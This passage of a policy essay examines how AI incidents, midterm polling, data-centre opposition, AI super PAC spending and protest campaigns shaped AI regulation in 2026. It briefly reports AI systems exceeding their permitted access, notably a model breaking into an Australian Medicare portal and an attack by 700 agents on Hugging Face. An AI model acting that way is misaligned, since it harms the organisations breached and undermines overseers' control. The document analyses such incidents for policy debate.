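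If most voters already accept that AI could get out of control, persuading more voters is unlikely to get a law passed.

### Why an incident may not lead to a law

To pass a law quickly after an incident, legislators need a nearly finished bill that enough of them support. In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, many of them children. The next year Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. It could act that quickly partly because it had been arguing over a drug bill since 1933 and could add to that bill instead of writing a new one.

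In July 2026 Congress had no comparable AI bill and little time, because members were about to campaign for the midterm elections. *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI* (Shutt, 2026) reported that nobody expected the two chambers to act when they returned for a brief session in mid-September. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that by 4 December several bills and drafts were circulating, but legislators had not agreed on their main ideas or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, intend to try again in 2027.

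Late disclosure can also weaken an incident's effect, because officials and the public may learn of it at different times. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew first, then officials, then the public. The dates in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that OpenAI documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, and took at least another 29 days to email the agency responsible. It sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later.

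By then the agency had taken the portal offline, so the public had no ongoing emergency to react to. Officials also wanted to control when the breach was announced. The agency's security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement.

In Australia, however, the delay probably helped the case for new rules. It was easier for people to understand that a company had kept quiet for weeks about breaking into a government website than to judge how serious it was that a model had seen some unpublished statistics. Australia's deputy prime minister had met Altman in early September without hearing about the breach, though OpenAI said Altman did not know about it at the time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies said at the 6 October hearing that they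 would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches. With their support, a reporting duty should meet weaker organised opposition than most AI rules.

An undisclosed incident cannot influence policy, and OpenAI's representative agreed that Australia might never have found the Medicare breach without the company's email. The United States does not generally require companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their AI. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by giving developers and the public a way to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office (Office of the Governor of California (2025)). Better reporting would also give governments a more accurate idea of how common such incidents are, because they now learn mostly about the ones that companies look for and choose to reveal.

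The lack of visible victims may help explain why Congress did not act on the Hugging Face attack. Late disclosure cannot explain it, because the attack became public within days. Apart from Hugging Face itself, few people could say that the attack had harmed them. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, the agency rated it "low impact", and the Australian police never opened a criminal investigation. The case for new rules therefore depends on what a more capable system might do later, which is harder to show on television than a poisoned child. The lack of victims also limits Hawley's proposal, because a company that pays only after its product has hurt someone would owe very little for an incident that was mainly a warning.

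Trump's opposition was probably the largest obstacle in Washington. He objects to measures that might slow the AI industry, which he considers vital to competition with other countries and to the stock market. He could veto a bill, which would take two-thirds of both chambers to override. He could also offer a milder alternative. The accord came one day before Hawley's hearing, and legislators who preferred to wait could now say that the companies had agreed to outside audits. The timing doesn't show that the White House meant to weaken the hearing. Birkland observed that some groups try to contain an issue after a focusing event, and a voluntary agreement is one way to do that.

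Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted the rules, so a breach that exposed some health statistics led to a firmer official commitment there than an attack by 700 agents did in the United States. Australia's government was itself a victim of the breach, and the company at fault was foreign. The government still had commercial reasons to be cautious about regulating, because it wanted AI companies to train their models in Australia and OpenAI was already involved in building a large data centre near Sydney. Albanese argued that without "social licence", meaning public acceptance of the industry, those companies would not have the support of the communities where they wanted to build.

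## Does concern about AI decide votes?

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected a new Congress, and some also voted on data centres. The elections gave voters a chance to show how much their communities accepted the AI industry. Democrats won both chambers, but polls differ on whether AI had much to do with that.

In the exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. In a New York Times/Siena poll in October, fewer than 1% named them as the most important issue. In a Gallup poll that month, they ranked tenth among eleven issues.

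### Why the polls disagree

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, credits its exit-poll figures to NBC News. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) cites CBS exit polls in reporting that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Both sets of figures come from one survey, which the research firm SSRS (2026) conducted for six television networks and the Associated Press. The networks write the questions together, according to SSRS's (2025) methods statement for the previous year's edition.

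Voters in this survey could call several issues a major factor, so Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) overstated the result when it reported that a majority had called data centres a "top issue". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation of AI, notes that AI came last in several of the NBC exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption.

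The New York Times/Siena poll surveyed 3,494 voters between 12 and 19 October, so 1% is about 35 people. According to the Cato Institute, voters were asked which issue mattered most in deciding how to vote for Congress, but according to Financial Express' *Democrats gain ground ahead of midterms*, they were asked for the country's most important problem. Either way, each voter gave one answer. The economy came first with 22%, and inflation came second with only 11%.

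Gallup interviewed 1,057 registered voters by telephone between 1 and 19 October. In earlier midterms it asked people to rate each issue separately, from "extremely important" to "not that important", and it reported the 2026 results on the same scale. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* puts the share who called the economy extremely important at 50%, and the share for climate change, which came last, at 29%. AI ranked tenth of the eleven issues, one place above climate change, so even with that low rank, roughly three in ten voters or more must have called it extremely important.

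Among other polls, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) and an AP-NORC poll, described in Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, let people rate each issue separately. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked for the single biggest issue.

| Poll, 2026 | What voters did | Result for AI |
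|---|---|---|
| SSRS exit poll, November | Rated AI and data centres as a factor in their vote | 56% crucial or major |
| Pew, October | Rated 16 issues separately | 44% very important (11th) |
| AP-NORC, October | Said which tasks should be high priorities for Congress | About 40% for new AI laws |
| Gallup, October | Rated 11 issues separately | 10th |
| Echelon Insights, June | Chose the biggest issue from a list | 1% first, 4% first or second |
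| New York Times/Siena, October | Named one issue | Under 1% |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | Named one problem in their own words | Too few answers for a category |

Voters can rate an issue highly without having to choose it over others. Pew's percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of the sixteen issues very important. A question that allows only one answer has the opposite fault, because it doesn't distinguish a voter's second concern from something she has never thought about.

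The categories also overlap. Suppose a woman in Ohio blames a new data centre for a $30 rise in her monthly electricity bill. She might tell a pollster that her most important issue is the cost of living, and also that data centres were a major factor in her vote. Both answers are true, so she is counted in the 56% but not in the 1%. The exit poll also groups her with someone who fears that AI will escape human control, although the two may want quite different laws.

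Neither method measures how many votes AI changed. Suppose 560 of 1,000 voters call AI a major factor. For 540 of them, it only adds to reasons they already had for their choice. The other 20 switch from the Republican to the Democrat, which moves the margin by 40 votes, or four percentage points. This would decide a close race even if all 20 named the cost of living as their most important issue. The 56% is therefore a very loose upper limit on the share of votes AI changed, and the figure of under 1% doesn't show that AI's influence was small.

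### How data centres became the local form of the issue

Americans are more likely to see a data centre than an AI laboratory. Data centres are warehouses full of computers that train or run AI models. Residents in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* complained that the buildings hum, lower the value of nearby homes, and use a lot of water and energy. Critics also blame them for higher utility bills.

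A large data centre can raise electricity bills far beyond its neighbourhood. It may use as much electricity as a city, and the local utility may have to build power stations and transmission lines to supply it. If regulators let the utility recover this cost from all its customers, a family fifty miles away helps to pay. Downs expected attention to a problem to fade when only a minority suffered from it, so an issue that raises everyone's electricity bill should hold attention longer than one that only annoys the neighbours.

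People can also influence whether a data centre gets built. Its developer usually needs land, permits and a power connection, and a county board can refuse or delay some of these. The same board cannot make OpenAI test a model before releasing it. Someone who dislikes AI for any reason is therefore more likely to achieve something at a planning meeting than by writing to Congress.

Opposition to data centres grew during 2026. Annenberg polls cited by PBS News found 49% opposed early in the year and 61% in the summer. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a May Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their own community. In the November exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose one. The pollsters asked different questions of different groups, so only the two Annenberg figures can be compared to show a trend.

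A poll by the AP-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute found that Americans had also grown more concerned about AI's effects on the environment over the previous year (PBS News, *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, 2026).

CBS News found that majorities in urban, suburban and rural areas of the states it examined opposed new data centres. People who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having one nearby, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to it. So opposition is connected with people's views of AI, not only with concerns about noise and water. In an earlier CBS poll, however, more people thought data centres would be good for local tax revenue than thought they would be bad for it.

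Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The Cato Institute adds that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to rules requiring approval or a change of zoning. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the result probably overstates how likely an average American town would be to vote against data centres.

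These results are also much better evidence of voters' opinions than of how much the issue matters to them. People voting on a ballot measure don't have to weigh data centres against abortion, taxes and the war in Iran, as they would when choosing a senator, and their votes count just as much if they care only slightly. A county could reject a data centre by 70% to 30% without one resident changing their choice for Congress.

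The bans may do little to restrain advanced AI. A developer that cannot build in one Ohio county can try a different county or country. The Cato Institute points to Google's announcement of a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia and to Elon Musk's renewed interest in data centres in space. If enough places refused, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, which might slow development somewhat, but a company could still train a dangerous model anywhere that allowed data centres.

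### How candidates responded

Candidates acted as if the issue could lose them votes. In 2025 Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the advocacy group Public Citizen found the state was still issuing some, which led the state to shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only", promised a moratorium on data-centre construction and beat him.

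Democrats also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the winners in all three states had taken a hard line on data centres. In Ohio's Senate race, the Republicans' campaign committee had warned that data centres were an "anchor" around the neck of their incumbent, Jon Husted, who had voted for tax breaks for data centre developers. He lost to Sherrod Brown.

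This was quite a change from the spring, when Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% included AI and data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. The staff were right about the leading issue, but they may have missed that candidates could use data centres to talk about it. Promising to make a data centre pay for its own power lines sets a candidate apart from others who promise lower prices, because it gives the candidate somebody to blame and something specific to do.

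Pew's figures help explain why so few candidates defended data centres. Among registered voters, 61% disliked political leaders who support building them nearby and 8% liked such leaders. Even among people who preferred Republican candidates, 44% disliked such leaders, about three times the 14% who liked them, though 42% did not care either way.

### Where the AI money went

The AI industry could also influence the campaign through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited money on an election if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that Stan cites. That is a lot for one subject, though *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Musk alone contributed more than $400 million to the midterms.

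Two rival networks dominated the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million, while the company gave millions to an associated non-profit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

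Leading the Future took its approach from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. A group using this approach raises a large fund, spends heavily against a few legislators who favour strict rules, and supports friendly candidates in both parties. It does not need to persuade voters about AI or cryptocurrency, because a legislator who sees a colleague lose after an expensive campaign may decide that regulating the industry is not worth the risk.

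The approach got its main test in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the New York law on frontier developers that the governor signed in December 2025. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, more than a quarter of AI super PAC spending in the whole cycle.

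Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters weren't choosing between a supporter and an opponent of regulation. Leading the Future could claim to have helped beat a prominent adversary, but it did not gain an ally. Public First spent almost twice as much as its rival and lost, so the race doesn't suggest that money decides such contests either.

Both networks became cautious after the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where its candidates were likely to win anyway.

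The exception was South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, though Newsweek put the figure at $4.5 million. Her Democratic challenger, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements that called her "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about data centres than about the cost of living. Graham lost a seat that Republicans had expected to keep. The money may have helped Andrews by giving her evidence for this attack, but Graham was also running in a very bad year for Republicans.

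Curi reports that the television and digital advertisements from both networks largely avoided AI. If an AI-funded advertisement praises a candidate's record on crime, the election result is not evidence of what voters think of AI. Smaller groups did campaign on AI. Guardrails Alliance, which supports stricter rules, attacked candidates of both parties over their positions on AI. It also backed Abdul El-Sayed, who called AI the most important issue of his campaign and won a Senate seat in Michigan. One victory in a Democratic year is weak evidence that concern about AI decides votes, but it shows that a candidate could make AI his main subject and still win a major statewide race.

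In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election.

### A Democratic year

President Trump's approval was 36% in the October New York Times/Siena poll, and Democrats led by ten points when voters heard the names of the candidates in their districts. Nearly two-thirds disapproved of his handling of the war in Iran, which had helped push petrol prices above $4 a gallon. Republicans would very probably have lost seats even if no one had built a data centre that year.

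Newsweek tried to identify AI's effect on the results by scoring every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI "booster". It reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters, and concluded that the lawmakers who most favoured AI were the most likely to lose. Supporting that conclusion requires a comparison with the Republicans who won. Suppose 26 of the 30 Republicans in competitive seats were boosters. If 15 of the 30 lost for reasons unrelated to AI, about 13 of the losers would still be boosters. Newsweek's scores also show that Republicans were on average much more favourable to data centres than Democrats were, so supporters of data centres were bound to do badly in a year when Republicans did.

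The evidence from the defeated senators is even weaker. Two of the five had booster scores. Newsweek reached its figure of 60% by also counting Graham, because of the money she received.

Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, found that most Republicans supported by either network lost. If voters had punished candidates for opposing AI rules, Republicans supported by Public First should have done noticeably better than those supported by Leading the Future. The tally is crude, and voters may not have known which network supported whom. Still, it suggests that party mattered far more than a candidate's supporters in the AI industry.

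Climate Power, a group that campaigns against fossil fuels, published a Hart Research poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The group has an interest in the result. Even if the figure is right, voters who prefer the Democrats on data centres can still choose a candidate because of petrol prices.

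The parties' standing on AI also seems to have moved with their standing on other issues. In September, the New York Times/Siena poll found that slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, described this as the poll's only good news for Republicans. In October, the same pollsters found Democrats ahead by at least eight points on a list of issues that included AI. Campaign advertisements may have changed some minds about AI, but people who had turned against Republicans over prices or the war may simply have started to prefer Democrats on almost any issue.

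Pew found that 54% of voters who favoured Democrats called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who favoured Republicans. A similar caution applies here, because the gap may not be specific to AI. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Democrats gave greater importance to most issues.

The exit poll gives better evidence of how often opposition to data centres did not change people's votes. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having a new one in their area and still overwhelmingly voted Republican. In the Cato Institute's figures, the share who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor was 57% in Texas, 55% in Ohio and 53% in Mississippi, all close to the national 56%. The issue therefore mattered about as much in Texas and Ohio as it did nationally, despite prominent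 campaigns against data centres in both states, though it might have mattered less there without them.

To measure the effect properly, a researcher could compare voting districts close to a proposed data centre with otherwise similar districts further away. If Democrats had gained seven points since the last election in the closer districts and five in the others, data centres might account for the two-point difference. The comparison would still miss the effect of higher bills, because people in both groups would pay them.

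On the available evidence, AI probably decided few votes by itself. It may well still have decided some close races, mostly by giving Democrats a concrete example of the high prices and corporate influence that voters already disliked.

### What the result put on the agenda

Politicians have to act before anyone can determine why they won, and after the election many Democrats believed that voters wanted AI restrained. Technology shares fell sharply that Thursday, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development and partly because they had doubts about the industry's profits.

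*Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, describes bills that Democrats plan to introduce after they take over in January 2027. Some would protect households from electricity costs caused by data centres, one of the priorities named by Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts representative, plans to require independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and to make clear that companies can be liable when their AI systems cause harm. El-Sayed wants an independent agency to regulate AI.

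The Associated Press also lists mandatory incident reports among the leading proposals, along with a "kill switch" that would let certain companies stop their systems during a breach. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, has gone further, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence. He has also treated the local ballot results as a reason for a national ban on data centres, but voters who reject a data centre in their own town do not necessarily want to ban them everywhere.

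Only the legislation on electricity costs clearly follows from the campaign. Voters' anger about their electricity bills was not a request for independent tests of advanced models, even if most of them would support such tests when a pollster described them. Democrats could satisfy much of the demand they heard in November without passing any rule about what AI systems can do. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten registered voters said lowering the cost of living should be one of Congress's highest priorities, twice as many as said new AI laws should be a high priority.

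By early December, senators had not decided whether to create a new committee for AI. A select committee, which the Senate sets up for one particular subject, could bring together work now divided among several committees and be the obvious place to send a bill on advanced AI. It would also be what Baumgartner and Jones call a new venue, with members who had a reason to keep working on the subject after news coverage declined. But the chairs of existing committees may not want a new one, because they would have to give up some control over a subject that has become important.

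Control of the existing House committees lets Democrats call witnesses, demand documents and choose the subjects of hearings without a new committee or the president's signature. Greg Casar, who leads the progressive Democrats in the House, wants the heads of AI companies to testify under oath. In October, Zoe Lofgren of California and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI had acted in ways its designers did not intend. Companies can easily give vague answers to a request from the minority, but after January the same members can follow it with a subpoena.

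Republicans are most likely to support AI legislation that addresses catastrophic risk. Josh Hawley held the September hearing on "rogue AI", and members of both parties sponsored the July bill that would let officials shut down dangerous systems. Some Republicans have since joined Democrats in proposals to slow AI development. They are a minority of their party, but Democrats would need Republican votes to override a Trump veto.

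Democrats could also attach AI rules to a large bill that Congress must pass each year, such as the one authorising defence spending. A president who vetoes such a bill loses everything else in it. This may not work, since supporters of preemption tried it in 2025 and failed. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate", and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

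A narrower deal would be easier to reach. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats look for overlap with the White House's March recommendations. In them, the White House asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI. The Cato Institute also sees room for agreement on data privacy and on chatbots used by young people. Congress could pass a law on electricity costs and children's chatbots with Trump's support, but it might not require any testing of advanced models.

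## Does broad engagement create pressure that expert advocacy cannot?

The ballot campaigns against data centres mobilised far more people than any campaign about advanced AI, but the rules that cover advanced AI came mostly from people who worked quietly with officials. The Transformer article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this "inside game" with the transparency rules in Biden's executive order, Britain's AI institute and the testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. But Trump then revoked the order, and the EU moved to delay and weaken parts of its law.

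Many supporters of broad engagement conclude that experts can get a rule written but cannot protect it. Others would want the public involved even if expert advocacy were succeeding.

### Consent

Developers of advanced AI are taking risks with the lives of people who may never use their products. If it is wrong to impose a serious risk on people without their agreement, and people cannot agree to something they have never heard of, then somebody has to tell them about the risk and ask whether they accept it. *UK Compass*, a study of British opinion on AI, quotes Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, as saying, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

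On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". Hundreds of public figures signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The requirement for public buy-in is unusual because it would keep the ban in place without public support, even if every scientist thought development was safe.

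Voters elect representatives so they don't have to decide every technical question themselves, and no decision about AI could win everyone's agreement. A ban would also bind people who hadn't agreed to it, including patients whom a more capable AI might have cured. So consent can't mean that each person has a veto. But an election gives the winner little authority over superintelligence if no candidate has explained what they would do about it. A weaker version of the argument is convincing, which is that people should know about the decision and have some way to refuse it.

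Even the weaker form of the consent requirement limits what campaigners may do. If a mother signs a petition because of an advertisement about chatbots and children, she has not agreed to a ban on superintelligence, even if the campaign counts her as a supporter of one. The need for consent is a better reason to inform or consult people, for example in a citizens' assembly, than to mobilise them with whatever message works best.

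### A counterweight to industry

An AI company can offer a legislator campaign money, jobs in her district and lawyers to go through a bill line by line, while an academic can offer her good advice. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that the AI safety movement will never match the industry's "hard power in dollars and political influence" unless it allies with groups of voters.

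Research on American politics gives some reason to doubt that voters can exert this pressure. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 policy questions with the preferences of average citizens, wealthy citizens and interest groups. Average citizens had almost no independent influence on what the government did, and mass-membership groups had less influence than business groups. A larger AI movement might likewise have little influence on policy.

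A common reply is that most of those questions got little public attention. Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, argues that lobbying and technical expertise count for less once an issue becomes prominent. If he is right, making AI prominent matters more than enlarging the majority that already favours regulation. But prominence is not enough either. Gun control has been prominent in the United States for decades, and Congress has passed very little of what large majorities say they want.

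Campaigners can sometimes use a ballot measure to turn mild public support into pressure on legislators. In 2018 the property developer Alastair Mactaggart collected enough signatures to put a data privacy measure on California's ballot. The legislature passed its own privacy law in about a week so that he would withdraw the measure. Experts briefing legislators in private could not have made that threat. The supporters of SB 1047 went through the legislature instead, so Newsom could veto the bill even though most voters mildly favored it, whereas he could not have vetoed a measure passed by voters.

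### Supporters before the window opens

A policy window may last a few months, but an organisation with local branches, trained volunteers and friendly legislators takes years to build. Joseph Miller, who leads the British branch of the protest group PauseAI, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade. That campaign took 20 years, from the forming of its committee in 1787 to a ban in 1807, which would be too slow if dangerous AI arrived within a few years.

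Campaigners who build a movement early also risk having it fade before they need it. After the Hugging Face attack, Congress lacked an agreed bill, and a larger movement would not have written one. Advocates might do more good by spending their money on drafting bills than on building a movement. But somebody has to get a finished draft passed, and Birkland found that much depends on whether organised groups are ready when an event occurs. A group can keep its staff and mailing list even after its members lose enthusiasm.

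Europe's protests against genetically modified (GM) crops are an encouraging precedent. *Go Mobilize*, a forum post on their lessons for AI, credits them with a de facto moratorium in the late 1990s, although GM crops had produced no clear warning shot. But mad cow disease had just destroyed much of the public's trust in food regulators. Shoppers also gave up almost nothing by refusing GM food, whereas people who refuse AI often lose something they find useful.

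### Making moderate proposals look moderate

A legislator may privately favour testing requirements but worry that supporting them will make her look extreme. If protesters outside her office demand a halt to all AI development, a bill requiring tests starts to look like a compromise. Researchers call this a radical flank effect. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, told Transformer that radical groups can raise the profile of an issue or tarnish everyone who works on it.

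Her example of success is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the group's tactics, but Social Change Lab credits the protests with drawing so much attention to insulation that more moderate groups could win policy changes. This is one interpretation of one case, and the moderate groups might have succeeded without the protests.

A British randomised trial, *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, gives firmer evidence of a smaller effect. Among people who read an article about disruptive protest, the share who named the environment as one of the country's top problems rose by 13% from a baseline of 13%, which is less than two percentage points if the increase is relative. Support for environmental policies rose by 3%, but fewer readers called themselves environmentalists, and the article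 had no measurable effect on what they intended to do.

Association with protesters can also hurt AI safety organisations. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Anton Leicht, a commentator who opposes building a popular movement, had already warned that protesters could damage the reputation of other AI safety organisations. However, those organisations cannot prevent protests by keeping their own work private.

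### What the campaigns have achieved

PauseAI wants an international pause in the development of the most capable AI. Two or three protesters heckled from outside when Sam Altman spoke in London in May 2023, and a few dozen protested at Google DeepMind's offices in June 2025. Future Humanism estimates that about 500 people joined PauseAI's London march in February 2026, though other estimates are closer to 300. A separate protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

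*Go Mobilize* reports that AI protests, though small, have received far more press coverage than their size would suggest. Two months after the 2025 protest at DeepMind, 60 British parliamentarians signed a PauseAI letter accusing Google of breaking a promise about safety reporting, which Google denied. The timing doesn't show whether the protest helped, since collecting parliamentarians' signatures is ordinary lobbying.

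ControlAI, another campaign group, has done the most successful work of that kind. With three full-time staff, it persuaded more than 100 of the roughly 1,400 British parliamentarians in both houses to publicly support stronger AI safety measures. The staff met members privately, told them plainly about the risk of extinction, and asked them to sign a public statement. This work belongs partly to both approaches because it used private briefings to create a visible demand.

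Private briefings have won far more supporters in Parliament per employee than marches have. But a politician gives up little by signing in support, and neither approach has yet produced a British law on advanced AI. The government's promised AI bill has stalled. The comparison also omits any effect the marches had on members' willingness to take a meeting.

A campaign group could measure its own effect quite cheaply. Suppose ControlAI had listed 200 members of Parliament and briefed 100 of them, chosen at random. If 30 of the briefed MPs signed the statement and 5 of the others did, the briefings would account for about 25 signatures. PauseAI could similarly hold local events in randomly chosen constituencies and compare how the MPs there behaved with how MPs elsewhere did.

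MIRI changed its approach more than any other organisation. It spent most of its history on technical research, and Transformer writes that its leaders long treated persuading the public as a distraction. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. Soares toured to promote it and spoke at the San Francisco protest. In February 2026 they met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and Sanders later proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders was warning about AI before they met, but the book may well have made the meeting more likely.

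At a book event at Harvard University, attendees' median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which Soares co-wrote, reports that people who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. The 89 respondents had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and there was no comparison group. The survey is decent evidence that a talk can change an interested audience's views that evening, but not that the change lasts or leads anyone to act.

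There is little sign of a change nationally. Reuters/Ipsos polls taken before and after the book and the Future of Life Institute's statement came out found the same level of fear of losing control of AI. In 2026, only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a march on Washington named after the book, so the book did not turn many readers into protesters.

### Which warnings move people to act

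Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that the public has to be mobilised for AI to become salient, but that campaigners have been using the wrong message because warnings about extinction will not mobilise people. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological mechanisms that may affect how people respond to AI: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they are applying findings from other subjects and have no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect responses to AI.

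*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion. This is awkward for the claim that people pay little attention to the dangers of AI because they fear death and have nothing familiar to compare AI with. Those who make this claim reply that nuclear war did not feel remote to viewers, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many of whom remembered the Second World War. That explains why the danger seemed real to viewers, but not why a film about mass death didn't make them turn away. Fear of death therefore seems a weaker explanation than the lack of a familiar comparison.

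They also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random. For each question, they had to pick the messages most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. This method is called maximum difference scaling.

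Messages about jobs had the highest average score, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk had the lowest. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can pull down the average, as a single message about an AI therapist did by a wide margin for mental health. The existential risk messages may also have been poor examples.

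The method also ranks messages without showing how many people each would persuade to act. If a message about jobs would get 12% of people to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 11%, the ranking would be the same as if the figures were 40% and 2%. People may also misjudge what would make them act. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. So the highest-scoring theme could worry people a lot but lead few of them to call Congress.

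Social Change Lab's funding application on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, said there was virtually no research on how to mobilise people around AI. The group has since run a randomised trial in Britain, in which 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and then reported how willing they were to act. The results came out in March 2026. On an index where the most effective harm scored 100, extinction scored 14.

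| AI harm | Score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

These scores are relative, so they don't mean that 14% of readers would act. Extinction ranked at or near the bottom in two studies that used different methods in different countries, so that result is fairly solid. The results differ more on what works best. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind environmental damage in the British trial, so a campaign should test its messages in the country where it will use them. More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but signing takes much less effort than going to a meeting.

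Campaigns also need only a minority of the public. Trippenbach and colleagues used a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland to identify two groups that were worried about AI and unusually likely to take civic action. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI enthusiastically but fear for their own white-collar jobs. "World Guardians" are older and more affluent, and worry more about society than about themselves. Together they make up about 51 million people, roughly a tenth of the adults in those countries. A message that fails with the average voter might still work with one of these groups.

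ControlAI's success with parliamentarians suggests that the setting also matters. A politician in a private meeting has time to ask why experts believe something so strange, but a person reading one sentence in an online survey does not. An organisation could reasonably talk to legislators about extinction and to the public about jobs, as long as it is honest with both about its goals.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

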